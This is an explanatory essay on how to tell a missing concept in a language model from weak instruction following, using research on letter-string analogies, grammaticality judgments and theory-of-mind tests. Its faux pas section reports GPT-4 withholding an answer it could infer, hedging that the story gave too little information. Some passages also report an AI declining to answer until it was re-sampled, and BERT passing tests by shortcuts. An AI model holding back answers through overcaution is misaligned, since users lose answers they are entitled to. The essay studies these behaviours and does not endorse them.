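# Telling apart missing concepts from weak instruction following in model evaluations

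## What it means for a model to have a concept it does not show

A model evaluation is a test of what an artificial intelligence system can do. Most evaluations of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consist of written problems with agreed correct answers and produce a score. People then treat the score as a measure of an underlying ability, such as a grasp of grammar, an understanding of other people's beliefs, or the know-how to cause serious harm.

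A low score is hard to interpret because the model may lack the concept being tested, or may have it and fail for another reason. A concept here is, loosely, whatever lets a model correctly handle cases of some kind that it did not meet in training. A model that has the concept may still fail because the wording misled it, because the grader did not accept the form of its answer, or because its training has made it decline such questions. Weak instruction following, which means not doing what a prompt asks in the way it asks, is a different problem from a missing concept, and a better prompt or a little extra training will often fix it.

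### A dispute over letter strings

If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed puzzles like this as a simplified setting for studying analogy. In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave a large set of them to OpenAI's GPT-3 and to 57 undergraduates. GPT-3 scored above the students' average on most problem types. The psychologists concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in GPT-3 without training aimed at it.

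The ordinary alphabet and exercises that use it are all over the internet, though, so Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, put a shuffled alphabet in the prompt and posed the puzzles in that order. GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran the same kind of test on 263 online participants and three OpenAI models, moving between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet or replacing the letters with symbols. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. Human scores hardly changed as the alphabets became less familiar, while the models' scores fell, most of all on symbols. On the hardest problems, people and models all did badly and the contrast mostly disappeared. Lewis and Mitchell argue that a solver with the abstract idea would do equally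 well with any alphabet, so the models lack a robust version of that idea.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, had already answered the first round of this criticism by suggesting that problems with a shuffled alphabet may have tested counting rather than analogical reasoning. In one of their problems, the alphabet begins x y l k w b f z t n and, after two more letters, continues q a h v g m. If q a h v changes to q a h m, what does k w b f change to? The letter v is 16th and m is 18th, so the last letter moves forward two places. The letter f is 7th, so it becomes t, and the answer is k w b t. A solver could see this rule but miscount and choose z or n instead of t, and language models are known to be bad at counting items in a list.

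Webb and colleagues gave GPT-4 a tool for writing and running code. Without any hint, GPT-4 used it to look up the positions of letters, and it scored about as well as people did. Going by their error tables, it got 40 out of 60 problems right when the rule involved steps of one letter and 30 out of 60 when it involved steps of two. Of the 50 errors, 23 followed some other rule that also fitted the example, such as swapping the second and fourth letters when the intended rule was to sort the string. On one type of problem with steps of two, GPT-4 failed nine out of ten. It had not used the code to measure the step in those nine cases but had in the tenth, which favours the explanation that its difficulty was with counting.

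So the failures on shuffled alphabets do not show that GPT-4 could not do analogies, since the same model with some help produced right answers and stated the right rules. It is much less clear that counting was the obstacle. In the run without the code tool, the prompt asked for the answer alone. In the run with it, GPT-4 could reason at length before answering, and when it declined to answer because the pattern seemed too uncertain, the experimenters generated new responses until it gave an answer. Room to reason could account for much of the gain. Webb and colleagues did not report a run with free reasoning and no code, which would separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of the tool.

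Lewis and Mitchell's fuller study weakens the counting explanation. They asked the models directly for the letter before or after a given letter in each shuffled alphabet, and accuracy was generally high. This tested only single steps, which are easier than tracking several letters in the middle of a puzzle. But they also tested number grids with one cell missing, where there is no alphabet to count through. When they moved the blank from its usual place in the bottom right corner, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 correctly identified the blank's position in all nine cases tested. Some other side demand may explain the drop (a blank in the last cell lets the model simply continue the text), but that would need evidence.

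Both sides can accept all these numbers. They disagree about whether keeping one's place in an unfamiliar order is part of reasoning by analogy or a separate task that the puzzle also requires.

### Tokens, base models and post-training

A model can fail at several points between receiving a question and giving an answer, starting with how it takes in the text. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so "strawberry" may come in as "str", "aw" and "berry". *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) points out that models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry" because they have no direct access to the letters, which makes the failure closer to poor eyesight than to poor reasoning.

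Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A sampling procedure picks a token, adds it to the sequence, and the process repeats. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

$$P(u_1,\dots,u_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(u_i\mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})$$

Researchers can read the text a model produces, or they can compare the probabilities it assigns to alternative texts. These methods can give different results. For example, models' probabilities often separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones better than their answers do when someone asks them which sentence is better.

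The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order of training. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, over as many as trillions of tokens, to give higher probability to the tokens that actually come next. The result is a base model, which continues text and may well follow a question with more questions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on examples of instructions with good responses. Preference training, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards the answers that people prefer and also produces much of a model's politeness, caution and refusal. Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards uses an automatic checker to mark answers in mathematics or code as right or wrong. It has contributed a good deal to reasoning models, which write out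 long intermediate work.

All of this changes what a given prompt brings out, but whether it also changes what the model knows is unsettled. Van Duijn and colleagues list as an open question whether knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, with post-training serving only to find a good interface to tasks. On the original letter-string problems, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored slightly below the older GPT-3, and Lewis and Mitchell suggest that fine-tuning beyond plain text completion may be the reason. This is only weak evidence that post-training can hurt performance, since the GPT-3 version they used had also been through some instruction training.

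### Competence, performance and what comes between them

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished between competence, what a speaker knows of a language, and performance, how the speaker uses it on a given occasion. A student can pass an exam without competence by cheating, or fail despite having it because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, restate the distinction so that it does not depend on a human notion of knowledge. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under fair testing conditions.

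Millière and Rathkopf consider conditions fair when auxiliary factors, meaning factors outside the ability under test, do not impede the mechanisms behind the competence. This definition is somewhat circular, because one has to know roughly what the ability is before one can say what lies outside it, but it is still clear enough to use. They describe three sorts of auxiliary factor.

An auxiliary task demand is something a test requires beyond the ability it is meant to measure. It must lower the score and be conceptually independent of that ability. Millière and Rathkopf consider counting in the shuffled alphabet to be such a demand, since it is trivial for a person who can see the alphabet but hard for a model without tools.

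Limits on computation at test time are different because they restrict the resources for the main task without adding another. Millière and Rathkopf illustrate this with an experimental model that can refine its internal state over a variable number of steps before it answers. They gave it a sentence about putting glow sticks in mason jars, in which someone had to get larger jars "because the ___ were too big". With the same prompt and parameters, the model favoured "jars" after a few steps and "glow sticks" after more.

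In mechanistic interference, one process inside a network disrupts the output of another. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained small networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The networks learned a general method for these sums but still failed on new ones, because answers memorised from the training examples disrupted the method's results until further training removed them.

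### Four explanations of a failed test

A model may fail because it lacks the concept. It may also have the concept but fail because the prompt does not trigger it. Either nothing in the prompt calls the concept up, or the prompt leaves out something the model needs to use it, such as room for intermediate steps. A prompt can also call up the wrong thing, as in the old riddle about the surgeon who cannot operate on "my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and Grzankowski and colleagues note that models still gave this answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother was the parent who died. Third, the model may have the concept but misread the instruction or break the answer format, and so give a sensible answer to a different question. Finally, the model may have the answer but withhold it, by refusing or by not committing to an answer.

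A single failure fits all four. They come apart when researchers change something and test again.

| Explanation | Change the prompt | Compare base and post-trained versions | Train a little more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept absent | No wording brings reliable success on new items | Both versions fail, in their probabilities as well as their answers | Scores rise on items like the training examples and hardly elsewhere |
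| Present, not triggered | A cue, worked examples or room to reason lifts the score without giving away the answer | Either version may do better, depending on which habits the prompt sets off | A few examples suffice, and the gain carries over to unlike items |
| Instruction misread or format broken | A plainer request or more lenient marking recovers the score | The post-trained version does better on questions; the gap narrows when the test needs no instructions | Practice in the format alone, on unrelated content, repairs the failure |
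| Withheld | A forced choice, or an answer already begun for the model, brings out correct content | The base version answers where the post-trained one refuses or hedges | Light training removes the refusals without supplying the content |

These are tendencies, and some overlap. A prompt with worked examples can trigger a concept, clarify an instruction and fix a format all at once, so if adding examples raises the score, an evaluator cannot tell which of the three was the problem. Several explanations can also hold for one model on one test. In Webb and colleagues' experiment with the code tool, the 23 answers that followed a different valid rule look like misread instructions, the responses the experimenters regenerated were withheld answers, and the nine wrongly measured steps were failures to apply a skill.

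The column on training needs the most care, because training can teach a model a new concept as well as bring out one it already has. The argument therefore has to rest on the amount of training data. If a hundred examples produce an ability that usually takes millions to learn, the model probably already had it in some form.

### Is there anything behind the behaviour?

The linguist Roni Katzir takes the opposing view that a language model has no competence separate from what it does. This view has some appeal because a language model computes a single function from text to probabilities, and training shaped all of it for one purpose at a time. Nobody built in a store of knowledge with a separate, error-prone channel for expressing it. Crediting the right answers to competence and blaming the wrong ones on interference might therefore amount to choosing the outputs one likes. Someone defending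 the distinction could also excuse any failure by supposing some auxiliary factor that nobody has found yet.

Millière and Rathkopf discuss a related objection, that interference only shows the competence to be fragile. They reply that one can isolate the competent mechanism from the process that disrupts it, so the mechanism exists even when something suppresses its output. That is persuasive for clock arithmetic in small networks, but for a model the size of GPT-4 this isolation has mostly yet to be done. *Emergent symbolic mechanisms support abstract reasoning* (2025) makes a start by tracing components in language models that turn tokens into abstract variables, continue a pattern over those variables, and turn the result back into tokens. Finding such components does not show that they were active in a particular failed test. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*,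 proposes a useful standard, under which an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in producing that behaviour.

The claim that a model has a concept it does not show can be used to excuse any failure unless we specify what prevents the model from showing it. For example, we can test the claim that a model will succeed once it can look up letter positions, because the claim is wrong if the model still fails with that lookup.

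Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, say roughly that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". More exactly, a model can do X just when there is some set of background conditions, such as a prompting strategy and a sampling method, under which it reliably succeeds at X, across queries, whenever its output is best explained by its being directed at doing X. Trying in this sense does not require intentions. They propose a behavioural test for it, in which the output should change when someone alters a part of the input that matters to X and stay the same when someone alters a part that does not.

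On Harding and Sharadin's view, worked examples in a prompt get the model to attempt the right task, whereas asking for step-by-step reasoning makes it more likely to succeed when it does. RLHF typically makes a model much less likely to attempt harmful tasks without changing what would happen if it did, which is why clever prompts or light fine-tuning can bring the behaviour back. They admit that perfect refusal training would be a hard case for their view. If nothing could ever get the model to attempt the task, it would be odd to say that the model could still do it, yet it might remain true that the model would succeed if it tried.

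The success rate then depends on what counts as an attempt. GPT-4 with the code tool solved 70 of 120 letter-string problems, or 58%. Excluding the 23 answers that followed another valid rule, on the grounds that they were attempts at a different puzzle, raises the figure to 70 of 97, or 72%. Harding and Sharadin advise more caution the more outputs an evaluator discards. That seems right here, since picking the intended rule over other valid ones is arguably the whole point of the puzzle.

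### When success misleads

The test for trying is just as useful for detecting false successes. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 plus 34. The model answers 57, which is correct. If the user changes 23 to 24, the model still answers 57, so it was not adding. Harding and Sharadin give real examples. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using shortcuts such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premise. Its scores dropped when researchers wrote items on which the shortcuts gave wrong answers. GPT-4 did well on a set of cause-and-effect problems that it had largely memorised.

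A success that appears only after someone has changed the prompt or added a tool needs the same scrutiny, because the change may account for part of the success. Webb and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 might have memorised the answers. The training data of the version they used ran to December 2023, after Hodel and West had published the shuffled-alphabet problems, so Webb and colleagues also tested it on a new alphabet. The scores barely differed, which makes memorisation an unlikely explanation. In their worked example, however, the code turned q a h v and q a h m into 12, 13, 14, 15 and 12, 13, 14, 17 (counting from zero). This changed a puzzle in a strange alphabet into one about whole numbers, perhaps the most familiar sequence there is. GPT-4 would be expected to succeed from there even if it could reason well only over familiar sequences. Webb and colleagues could fairly answer that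 GPT-4 found the translation by itself, and that analogy means seeing one problem as another.

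## Grammar: asking for a judgment or reading the probabilities

In the letter-string dispute, each attempt to help the model also changed the puzzle. Grammar allows a cleaner test because researchers can check whether a model distinguishes grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones without asking it. They can then compare that result with the model's answers when asked.

### Two measurements on one pair of sentences

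A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in a single feature, which makes one grammatical and the other ungrammatical. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) uses the pair "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied".

To read the probabilities, researchers add up the logarithms of each sentence's token probabilities. The model passes if

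$$\log P(\text{every child has studied})>\log P(\text{every child have studied})$$

Here is how the sum might go, with invented numbers, natural logarithms and one token per word:

| Part of the sentence | With "has" | With "have" |
|---|---|---|
| "Every child" | −11.5 | −11.5 |
| The verb, given "Every child" | −3.0 (probability 0.05) | −6.9 (probability 0.001) |
| "studied", given everything before it | −6.2 (probability 0.002) | −5.8 (probability 0.003) |
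| Total | −20.7 | −24.2 |

The totals differ by 3.5, which makes the grammatical sentence about 33 times as probable as the other. The first two words add the same amount to both totals, and the last word is slightly more probable in the ungrammatical sentence, so the grammatical sentence's advantage comes from the verb.

To ask for a judgment, researchers put both sentences in a prompt, number them, and tell the model to reply with 1 or 2. Suppose the same imaginary model gives "1" a probability of 0.30 and "2" a probability of 0.45, whichever sentence comes first. It then always answers "2", which is correct in only one of the two orders, so it scores 50%. Anyone who saw only these answers would conclude that the model could not tell the sentences apart.

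Hu and Levy call this kind of question a metalinguistic prompt, because it asks for a statement about language. They compared the probabilities of "1" and "2" directly instead of sampling an answer, so unlucky sampling cannot explain a poor result in their experiments. But the model still has to interpret the question, connect each number with its sentence and express a preference in the required form. Millière and Rathkopf count this as an auxiliary demand, because they consider tracking grammaticality and reporting on it to be separate abilities.

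### How the gap varies with the prompt and the model

Hu and Levy tested six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 family (80 million to 3 billion parameters) and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. For grammar, they used 345 sentence pairs from the SyntaxGym test set and 390 from BLiMP, and wrote three versions of a question asking for a judgment. Reading the probabilities gave the best accuracy in almost every case. Showing the model both sentences worked better than asking whether a single sentence was good English, at least for the models that scored above chance.

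Hu and Levy ran similar comparisons on predicting the last word of a sentence and on choosing the more plausible of two words (such as "arrow" or "interview" after "The archer released the"). The less a task and its prompt resembled plain next-word prediction, the more weakly the model's answers correlated with its probabilities. So a wrong answer to a question about grammar is poor evidence that the model lacks the grammatical distinction. However, Hu and Levy gave the models no worked examples, and a better prompt might remove some of the gap between answers and probabilities.

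If the trouble lies in handling questions, being asked a question should hurt weaker models more. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested this on 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They borrowed the idea from developmental psychology, where a child may fail a test because the question is confusing. For grammar, they used 650 BLiMP pairs and a second set built from sentences in the dispute described below.

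Hu and Frank measured the gap between the two methods in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A model that scored 80% by probabilities and 50% when asked would have a gap of log 4 minus log 1, or about 1.4. In grammar, the gap shrank as models grew, but the trend was barely significant (p = 0.046). The gap was roughly flat in two model families, Pythia and OLMo, which scored at about chance when asked, at every size tested. The shrinkage was clearer for word prediction (p = 0.005). They also followed one OLMo model through its training and found that its word predictions levelled off early when they read them directly, while its answers to a question about the next word kept improving.

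There is stronger evidence that the gap exists than that it depends on model size, since Hu and Frank tried only one wording of each question. Base models also just continue text, so a score of 50% when asked may not reflect a model's grammar or even its grasp of the word "grammatical". Asking a trivial question in the same format, such as which of two numbered words is a colour, would help test whether the model can handle the format.

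### The dispute in PNAS

Dentella, Günther and Leivada gave a much less favourable assessment in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (PNAS, 2023). They asked two GPT-3 models, davinci2 and davinci3, and ChatGPT whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatically correct, and repeated every question ten times. Half the sentences were ungrammatical, and the set covered eight phenomena, such as adverb order and verb agreement.

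Accuracy was 59% for davinci2, 56% for davinci3 and 57% for ChatGPT, where guessing would give 50%. The models answered "yes" 74.7% of the time, and davinci3 did so 89.1% of the time. It therefore accepted nearly all the grammatical sentences and most of the ungrammatical ones. Consecutive answers to the same sentence differed about 22% of the time. Eighty people who judged the same sentences were much more accurate than the models on the ungrammatical ones, and their judgments became more consistent with repetition.

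The instability is weaker evidence than it seems, because these models sampled their answers. A model that always had a seven in eight chance of saying "yes" would still change its answer between consecutive trials 22% of the time. The bias towards "yes" is more serious, because it persisted when Dentella and colleagues kept only each model's more frequent answer to each sentence. They also anticipated the objection that the models had not understood the task, and replied that if critics may reject any test that works for people as unsuitable for models, nobody can test the claim that models have human-like language.

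Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied by writing a partner for each sentence and comparing the probabilities that davinci2 and davinci3 gave to the two. Both models were at or near the ceiling on every phenomenon except centre embedding, in which one clause sits inside another. People were below chance on that too, at 47.1%. The more surprising a sentence was to the models compared with its partner, the less likely people were to accept it, with correlations of −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3.

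They then repeated the questions with the exact instructions the human participants had seen, which asked for C if the sentence was correct and N if it was not. The bias towards "yes" disappeared for davinci3, so the format had produced much of it, but the bias remained for davinci2. Both models still performed near chance. This is the clearest sign in the exchange that a model can rank sentences well and still be unable to judge them accurately when asked. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which Dentella and colleagues had not tested, outperformed the human participants on the same prompt.

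Some of the disagreement was over what counts as correct. Dentella and colleagues had marked singular "themselves" as ungrammatical, though many speakers use it. They had also marked "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of participants accepted sentences of that type. Goldberg, Rakshit and Hu later found that the newer GPT-4o could match the judgments of either ordinary speakers or experts, depending on how the prompt framed the question. A model that gives the "wrong" answer may therefore be applying a different standard of correctness.

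### Can probabilities sort single sentences?

*Reply to Hu et al* (Leivada, Günther and Dentella, 2024) objected that the replacement test was easier because it compared each sentence with a partner sentence written by the experimenters, whereas people had judged each sentence alone. The paper argued that if probability reflects grammaticality, some probability cut-off should separate the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones. The best possible cut-off classified only 60% of the sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3, about the same accuracy as the models' original answers.

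We would expect that result even from a model that ranked every pair correctly. Each added word lowers a sentence's probability, and rare words lower it more. One of the grammatical items begins "The ancient manuscript that the grad student who the new card catalog had confused" and continues for another dozen words. Any sensible model of English will give it a far lower probability than the ungrammatical "Every child have studied". A cut-off on raw probability therefore sorts sentences largely by length and vocabulary.

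Linguists have corrections for this. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, describes a score called SLOR, which Lappin and colleagues had used to predict how acceptable people find single sentences:

$$\text{SLOR}(S)=\frac{\log P_m(S)-\log P_u(S)}{|S|}$$

Here P_m is the model's probability for the sentence, P_u is the probability it would have if each word occurred independently at its usual frequency, and |S| is the sentence's length. SLOR scores from a recurrent network (an older kind of language model) correlated at 0.53 with average human ratings. Scores from BERT and a similar model, XLNet, later reached 0.70 to 0.74 with a correction for length alone. Scores for single sentences can thus match human judgments fairly well, but not closely enough to decide every case. Leivada and colleagues did not apply such a correction, so their cut-off does not show that the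 probabilities lack grammatical information.

Their objection is stronger against the phrase "human-like". People can reject a sentence without being given a matched one to compare it with, and the minimal-pair test does not show that a model can do the same. They also found that Hu and colleagues had counted the output "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a correct answer of "C". That output looks more like a continuation of the text than a judgment, and it should not have counted as a success. It is also evidence of weak instruction following, which made the original test hard to interpret.

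### Nested clauses and the help that people received

Reading the probabilities can also underestimate a model. In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2 on sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red". The inner verb "holds" has to agree with "man", and the outer verb "are" with "keys". The researchers compared the probabilities of the singular and plural forms of each verb.

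The models made almost no errors on the inner verb when the sentence lacked "near the cabinet". Adding those three words brought every model below chance on one arrangement, a singular inner subject between two plural nouns. Earlier experiments had found that people also struggle with the inner verb but stay above chance. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the models fell short in recursive processing, the ability to handle a structure inside another of the same kind.

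Nobody had asked GPT-2 a question, so a badly worded question could not explain the result. But as Millière and Rathkopf point out, the human participants had received instructions, training and feedback on the task, whereas the models were given the sentences without any preparation.

Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, tried to correct this imbalance. According to Lappin, Lampinen tested two versions of the Chinchilla model, with 7 and 70 billion parameters, and put either two or eight example sentences before each test sentence. With two examples, the smaller model did at least as well as people overall and better on some of the more complex sentences. The larger model did better than people on almost all the structures. Both models improved significantly with eight examples. Lampinen noted that the two-example prompt contained less information than the instructions in the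 human experiments.

Chinchilla is much larger than GPT-2, so comparing the two papers mixes the effect of size with that of the examples. The improvement from two examples to eight is better evidence that the examples matter. Eight sentences could hardly teach a model English agreement from scratch. They may instead make nested clauses less unexpected, or make clear that the text is a series of carefully written sentences. In either case, the model already had most of the ability needed for the task.

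So a sentence's probability measured with no text before it is not neutral. Hu and Levy ran into the same problem in a small Mandarin trial, where one GPT-3.5 model scored 0.6 by probabilities and 0.8 when asked to choose between sentences. They suggest that the model, which OpenAI had optimised for English, benefited from having some Chinese in the prompt before scoring a Chinese sentence.

### Inside base and chat models

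A third method looks at the model's internal states. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2024) compares all three methods on the base and chat versions of Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen-7B. For the internal measurement, the researchers trained a separate probe for each layer of the network. Each probe is a simple classifier that predicts whether a sentence is acceptable from the layer's activity at the sentence's last token.

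On English syntax, prompted answers scored 56.1% and the probes scored 97%. Reading the probabilities generally gave scores in between. Instruction tuning, the training that produced the chat versions, significantly improved the prompted answers on grammar and left the probes' scores almost unchanged. This pattern would be expected if the base models already distinguished the sentences and instruction tuning helped them answer questions about those sentences. On pairs that tested everyday knowledge, such as whether a helmet or a cap can absorb shocks, instruction tuning made little difference to the prompted answers.

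He et al. conclude that the probes measure competence and could serve as a ground truth, which even the probabilities fall short of. Hu and Levy had suggested treating the probabilities as competence and the prompted answers as performance, so He et al. place competence one step further inside the model. It is doubtful that the probes can support this conclusion, because a probe learns from labelled examples and may learn to use information that the model itself never uses when it produces text. Yetman's standard, described earlier, also requires the internal state to help cause the model's behaviour, which a probe alone cannot show.

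He and colleagues guarded against one kind of false success. They trained the same classifier on random vectors, one fixed vector per sentence, and multiplied the real probe's score by 2(1 − r), where r is the score on the random vectors. A probe that scored 0.97 keeps that score if r is 0.5 but drops to about 0.78 if r is 0.6. However, random vectors contain no information about words, so this correction cannot detect a probe that relies on a telltale word. Their own results show some sign of this problem. On sentences with ellipsis (words left out because the context supplies them), the probe did well on the model's input layer, before the network had combined information across words. The finding about instruction tuning is more reliable than the 97% figure, because it compares base and chat versions under the same probe.

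### Frequency and missing probabilities

A preference for the grammatical sentence might reflect how often the model has seen certain words together. In the pair about the child, a model that had stored only three-word sequences could pass, because "every child has" is far more common than "every child have". The frequency of single words would favour the wrong sentence, since "have" is more common than "has". High scores on the nested sentences are harder to explain by local frequency. To choose "are" after "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds", a model has to connect the verb with a noun eight words back, past two singular nouns that would mislead it. Even so, a single pair can never rule out local frequency as the explanation.

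Test sets of minimal pairs can also miss errors that nobody thought to look for. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, searched for pairs on which two models disagreed about which sentence was more likely, then asked people to judge the same pairs. Of the nine models they tested, GPT-2 agreed with people most often. Its probabilities were informative about English, but they still departed from people's judgments in significant ways.

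Evaluators cannot make the comparison for many commercial models. OpenAI stopped giving users probabilities for arbitrary tokens from one of its GPT-3.5 models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper. Hu and Frank had to leave out models available only through a company's interface, and Hu and colleagues tested GPT-4 by prompting alone. A good prompted score can still be evidence that such a model has the grammatical knowledge being tested. If the score is bad, evaluators have no probabilities to check and can only vary the wording or add examples.

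This may matter less as models get better at answering questions. Lappin reports a 2026 experiment by Jang and colleagues, who compared models' ratings of sentences with people's, using sentences published after the models' training. An older model, llava-1.5, showed the familiar gap, with a correlation of 0.39 when prompted and at least 0.72 when measured by probabilities. Lappin attributes the low figure to the model not having been trained to follow prompts. Two newer open models did better when prompted. InternVL3-8B reached 0.88 when prompted and 0.72 by probabilities, and Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.84 and 0.79. GPT-4o had the highest prompted correlation, 0.89, but Jang and colleagues could compare the two methods only on the open models.

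## Social blunders: a test GPT-4 failed by not committing to an answer

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) studied theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people know, believe and want. They used GPT-4 through the ordinary ChatGPT website, without access to its output probabilities, and investigated one of its failures by changing the question. Their experiment is a good example of how to tell a missing ability from a reluctance to answer, although the models are now old. They ran GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 between April and November 2023, and Meta's LLaMA2-Chat in October and November.

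### The one test GPT-4 failed

Strachan and colleagues gave each model five kinds of test, in 15 separate chats per test, and gave the same tests to 250 people. GPT-4 did better than people at recognising irony, taking hints and explaining why characters say things that are not literally true. People and models were both almost perfect on stories about false beliefs. GPT-4 did worse than people only on the faux pas test, which is about social blunders.

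In one of the test's stories, Jill moves into a new house and puts up new curtains. Her best friend Lisa comes round, calls the curtains horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The last of four questions is "Did Lisa know the curtains were new?"

The correct answer is "no", although nothing in the story states it. People rarely tell a friend that something she has just bought is horrible, and it would be odd for Lisa to hope for new curtains if she knew these were new. She presumably thought they were old. About 92% of the human participants gave the expected answer.

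GPT-3.5 did even worse than GPT-4 and failed almost every story. LLaMA2-70B, the weakest of the three models on the other tests, beat the human participants and got a perfect score in all but one of its sessions.

Both GPT models recognised that the remark would hurt Jill. Only 2 of 349 responses said that the speaker knew, the opposite of the right answer. In the vast majority of their errors, the models said that the story contained too little information to tell.

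### Three explanations and one changed question

Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations for GPT-4's failure. The model might be unable to infer what the speaker knew. It might generate several possibilities, including the right one, but be unable to rank them, an idea they named after Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equally good bales of hay. Or it might infer that Lisa probably did not know but not say so out of excessive caution, which they called hyperconservatism.

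Strachan and colleagues first tried marking the answers more generously. In the paper's supplement, they gave credit whenever a model mentioned "did not know" as a possibility, even if it did not endorse it. The scores barely rose, so the models had rarely stated the right answer and then hedged. If GPT-4 could infer the right answer, the researchers would need a different question to show it.

The researchers therefore ran the test again and asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know. The three explanations predict different responses:

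| Explanation | Expected response to the new question |
|---|---|
| No inference | The model cannot produce "didn't know" as a plausible explanation |
| No ranking | The model offers several explanations as equally plausible |
| Excess caution | The model answers that the speaker more likely didn't know |

GPT-4 chose "didn't know" for all 15 stories in all 15 sessions. GPT-3.5 also improved greatly, but it needed a follow-up question on about 3% of items and failed to recognise the blunder on about 9%.

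The new wording added no facts about Lisa or the curtains, but it let the model answer without claiming to be certain. The result is consistent with the model being too cautious, and is evidence against it being unable to rank the possibilities. It is weaker evidence that the model inferred what Lisa knew, because the question now offered only two options. A model that couldn't make that inference could still pick one of them, and would get every story right by always picking "didn't know".

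GPT-4's explanations do not settle the matter either. The ones it added to correct answers were most often circular. For example, it said that Lisa probably did not know because she had spoken without realising. It rarely reasoned that she would have said something else if she had known.

### A control for the opposite bias

The speaker in a faux pas story never knows what makes the remark offensive, so the test cannot distinguish understanding from a habit of answering "didn't know". In the published peer reviews, one reviewer raised a similar worry. The reviewer asked GPT-4, without giving it a story, whether someone in the story had said something they shouldn't have, and it nearly always answered "yes". Strachan and colleagues replied that a bias towards "yes" could not explain GPT-4's errors, since almost none of them were "yes". They accepted, though, that a bias towards "didn't know"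 could explain its successes on the reworded test, as well as LLaMA2-70B's high score.

They wrote six new stories to check this, each in three versions that differed only in the speaker's final remark. In one story, Michael was an awkward boy who wrote poetry at school. At a reunion ten years later, he meets Amanda, who was in his English class. In the blunder version, Amanda tells him about an awkward boy who wrote poetry and says she hopes that boy isn't there. In the neutral version, she asks where the bar is. In the version that implies she knows who he is, she asks Michael whether he still writes poetry. The final question is the same in all three versions: whether Amanda more likely knew or didn't know that Michael was the boy from her class.

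A model that uses the story should answer "didn't know" more often after the blunder than after the neutral remark, and "knew" more often after the question about poetry. A model that always attributes ignorance will answer all three versions the same way. The control also detects a model that just picks the last option.

The answers of people, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 all shifted in both directions. LLaMA2-70B attributed ignorance more often after a blunder than after a neutral remark, but its answers did not differ significantly between the neutral remark and the one that implied knowledge (p = 0.18). Its answers to the first question, whether anyone had said something they shouldn't have, were more revealing. These are the shares of "yes" answers:

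| | Blunder | Neutral remark | Knowledge implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 15% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 71% | 88% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

LLaMA2-70B found something offensive even in a question about where the bar was. Its top score on the original test therefore owed a lot to bias and is poor evidence that it understood social blunders better than people do. It did respond to the blunders, so we can't say it ignored the stories. The evidence that it missed the implied knowledge is also fairly weak. The Bayes factor was 0.56, so the data were only about 1.8 times as probable if LLaMA2-70B made no distinction as if it made one.

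The control supports the claim that GPT-4 could infer what a speaker probably knew, because a fixed preference for one answer cannot produce shifts in both directions.

### Where did the caution come from?

Strachan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's caution may have come from OpenAI's measures against hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. This is plausible, since training a model not to assert things a text does not support might well teach it to answer that Lisa's knowledge is unclear. But their experiments used only chat versions, and testing this idea would require a base version of GPT-4.

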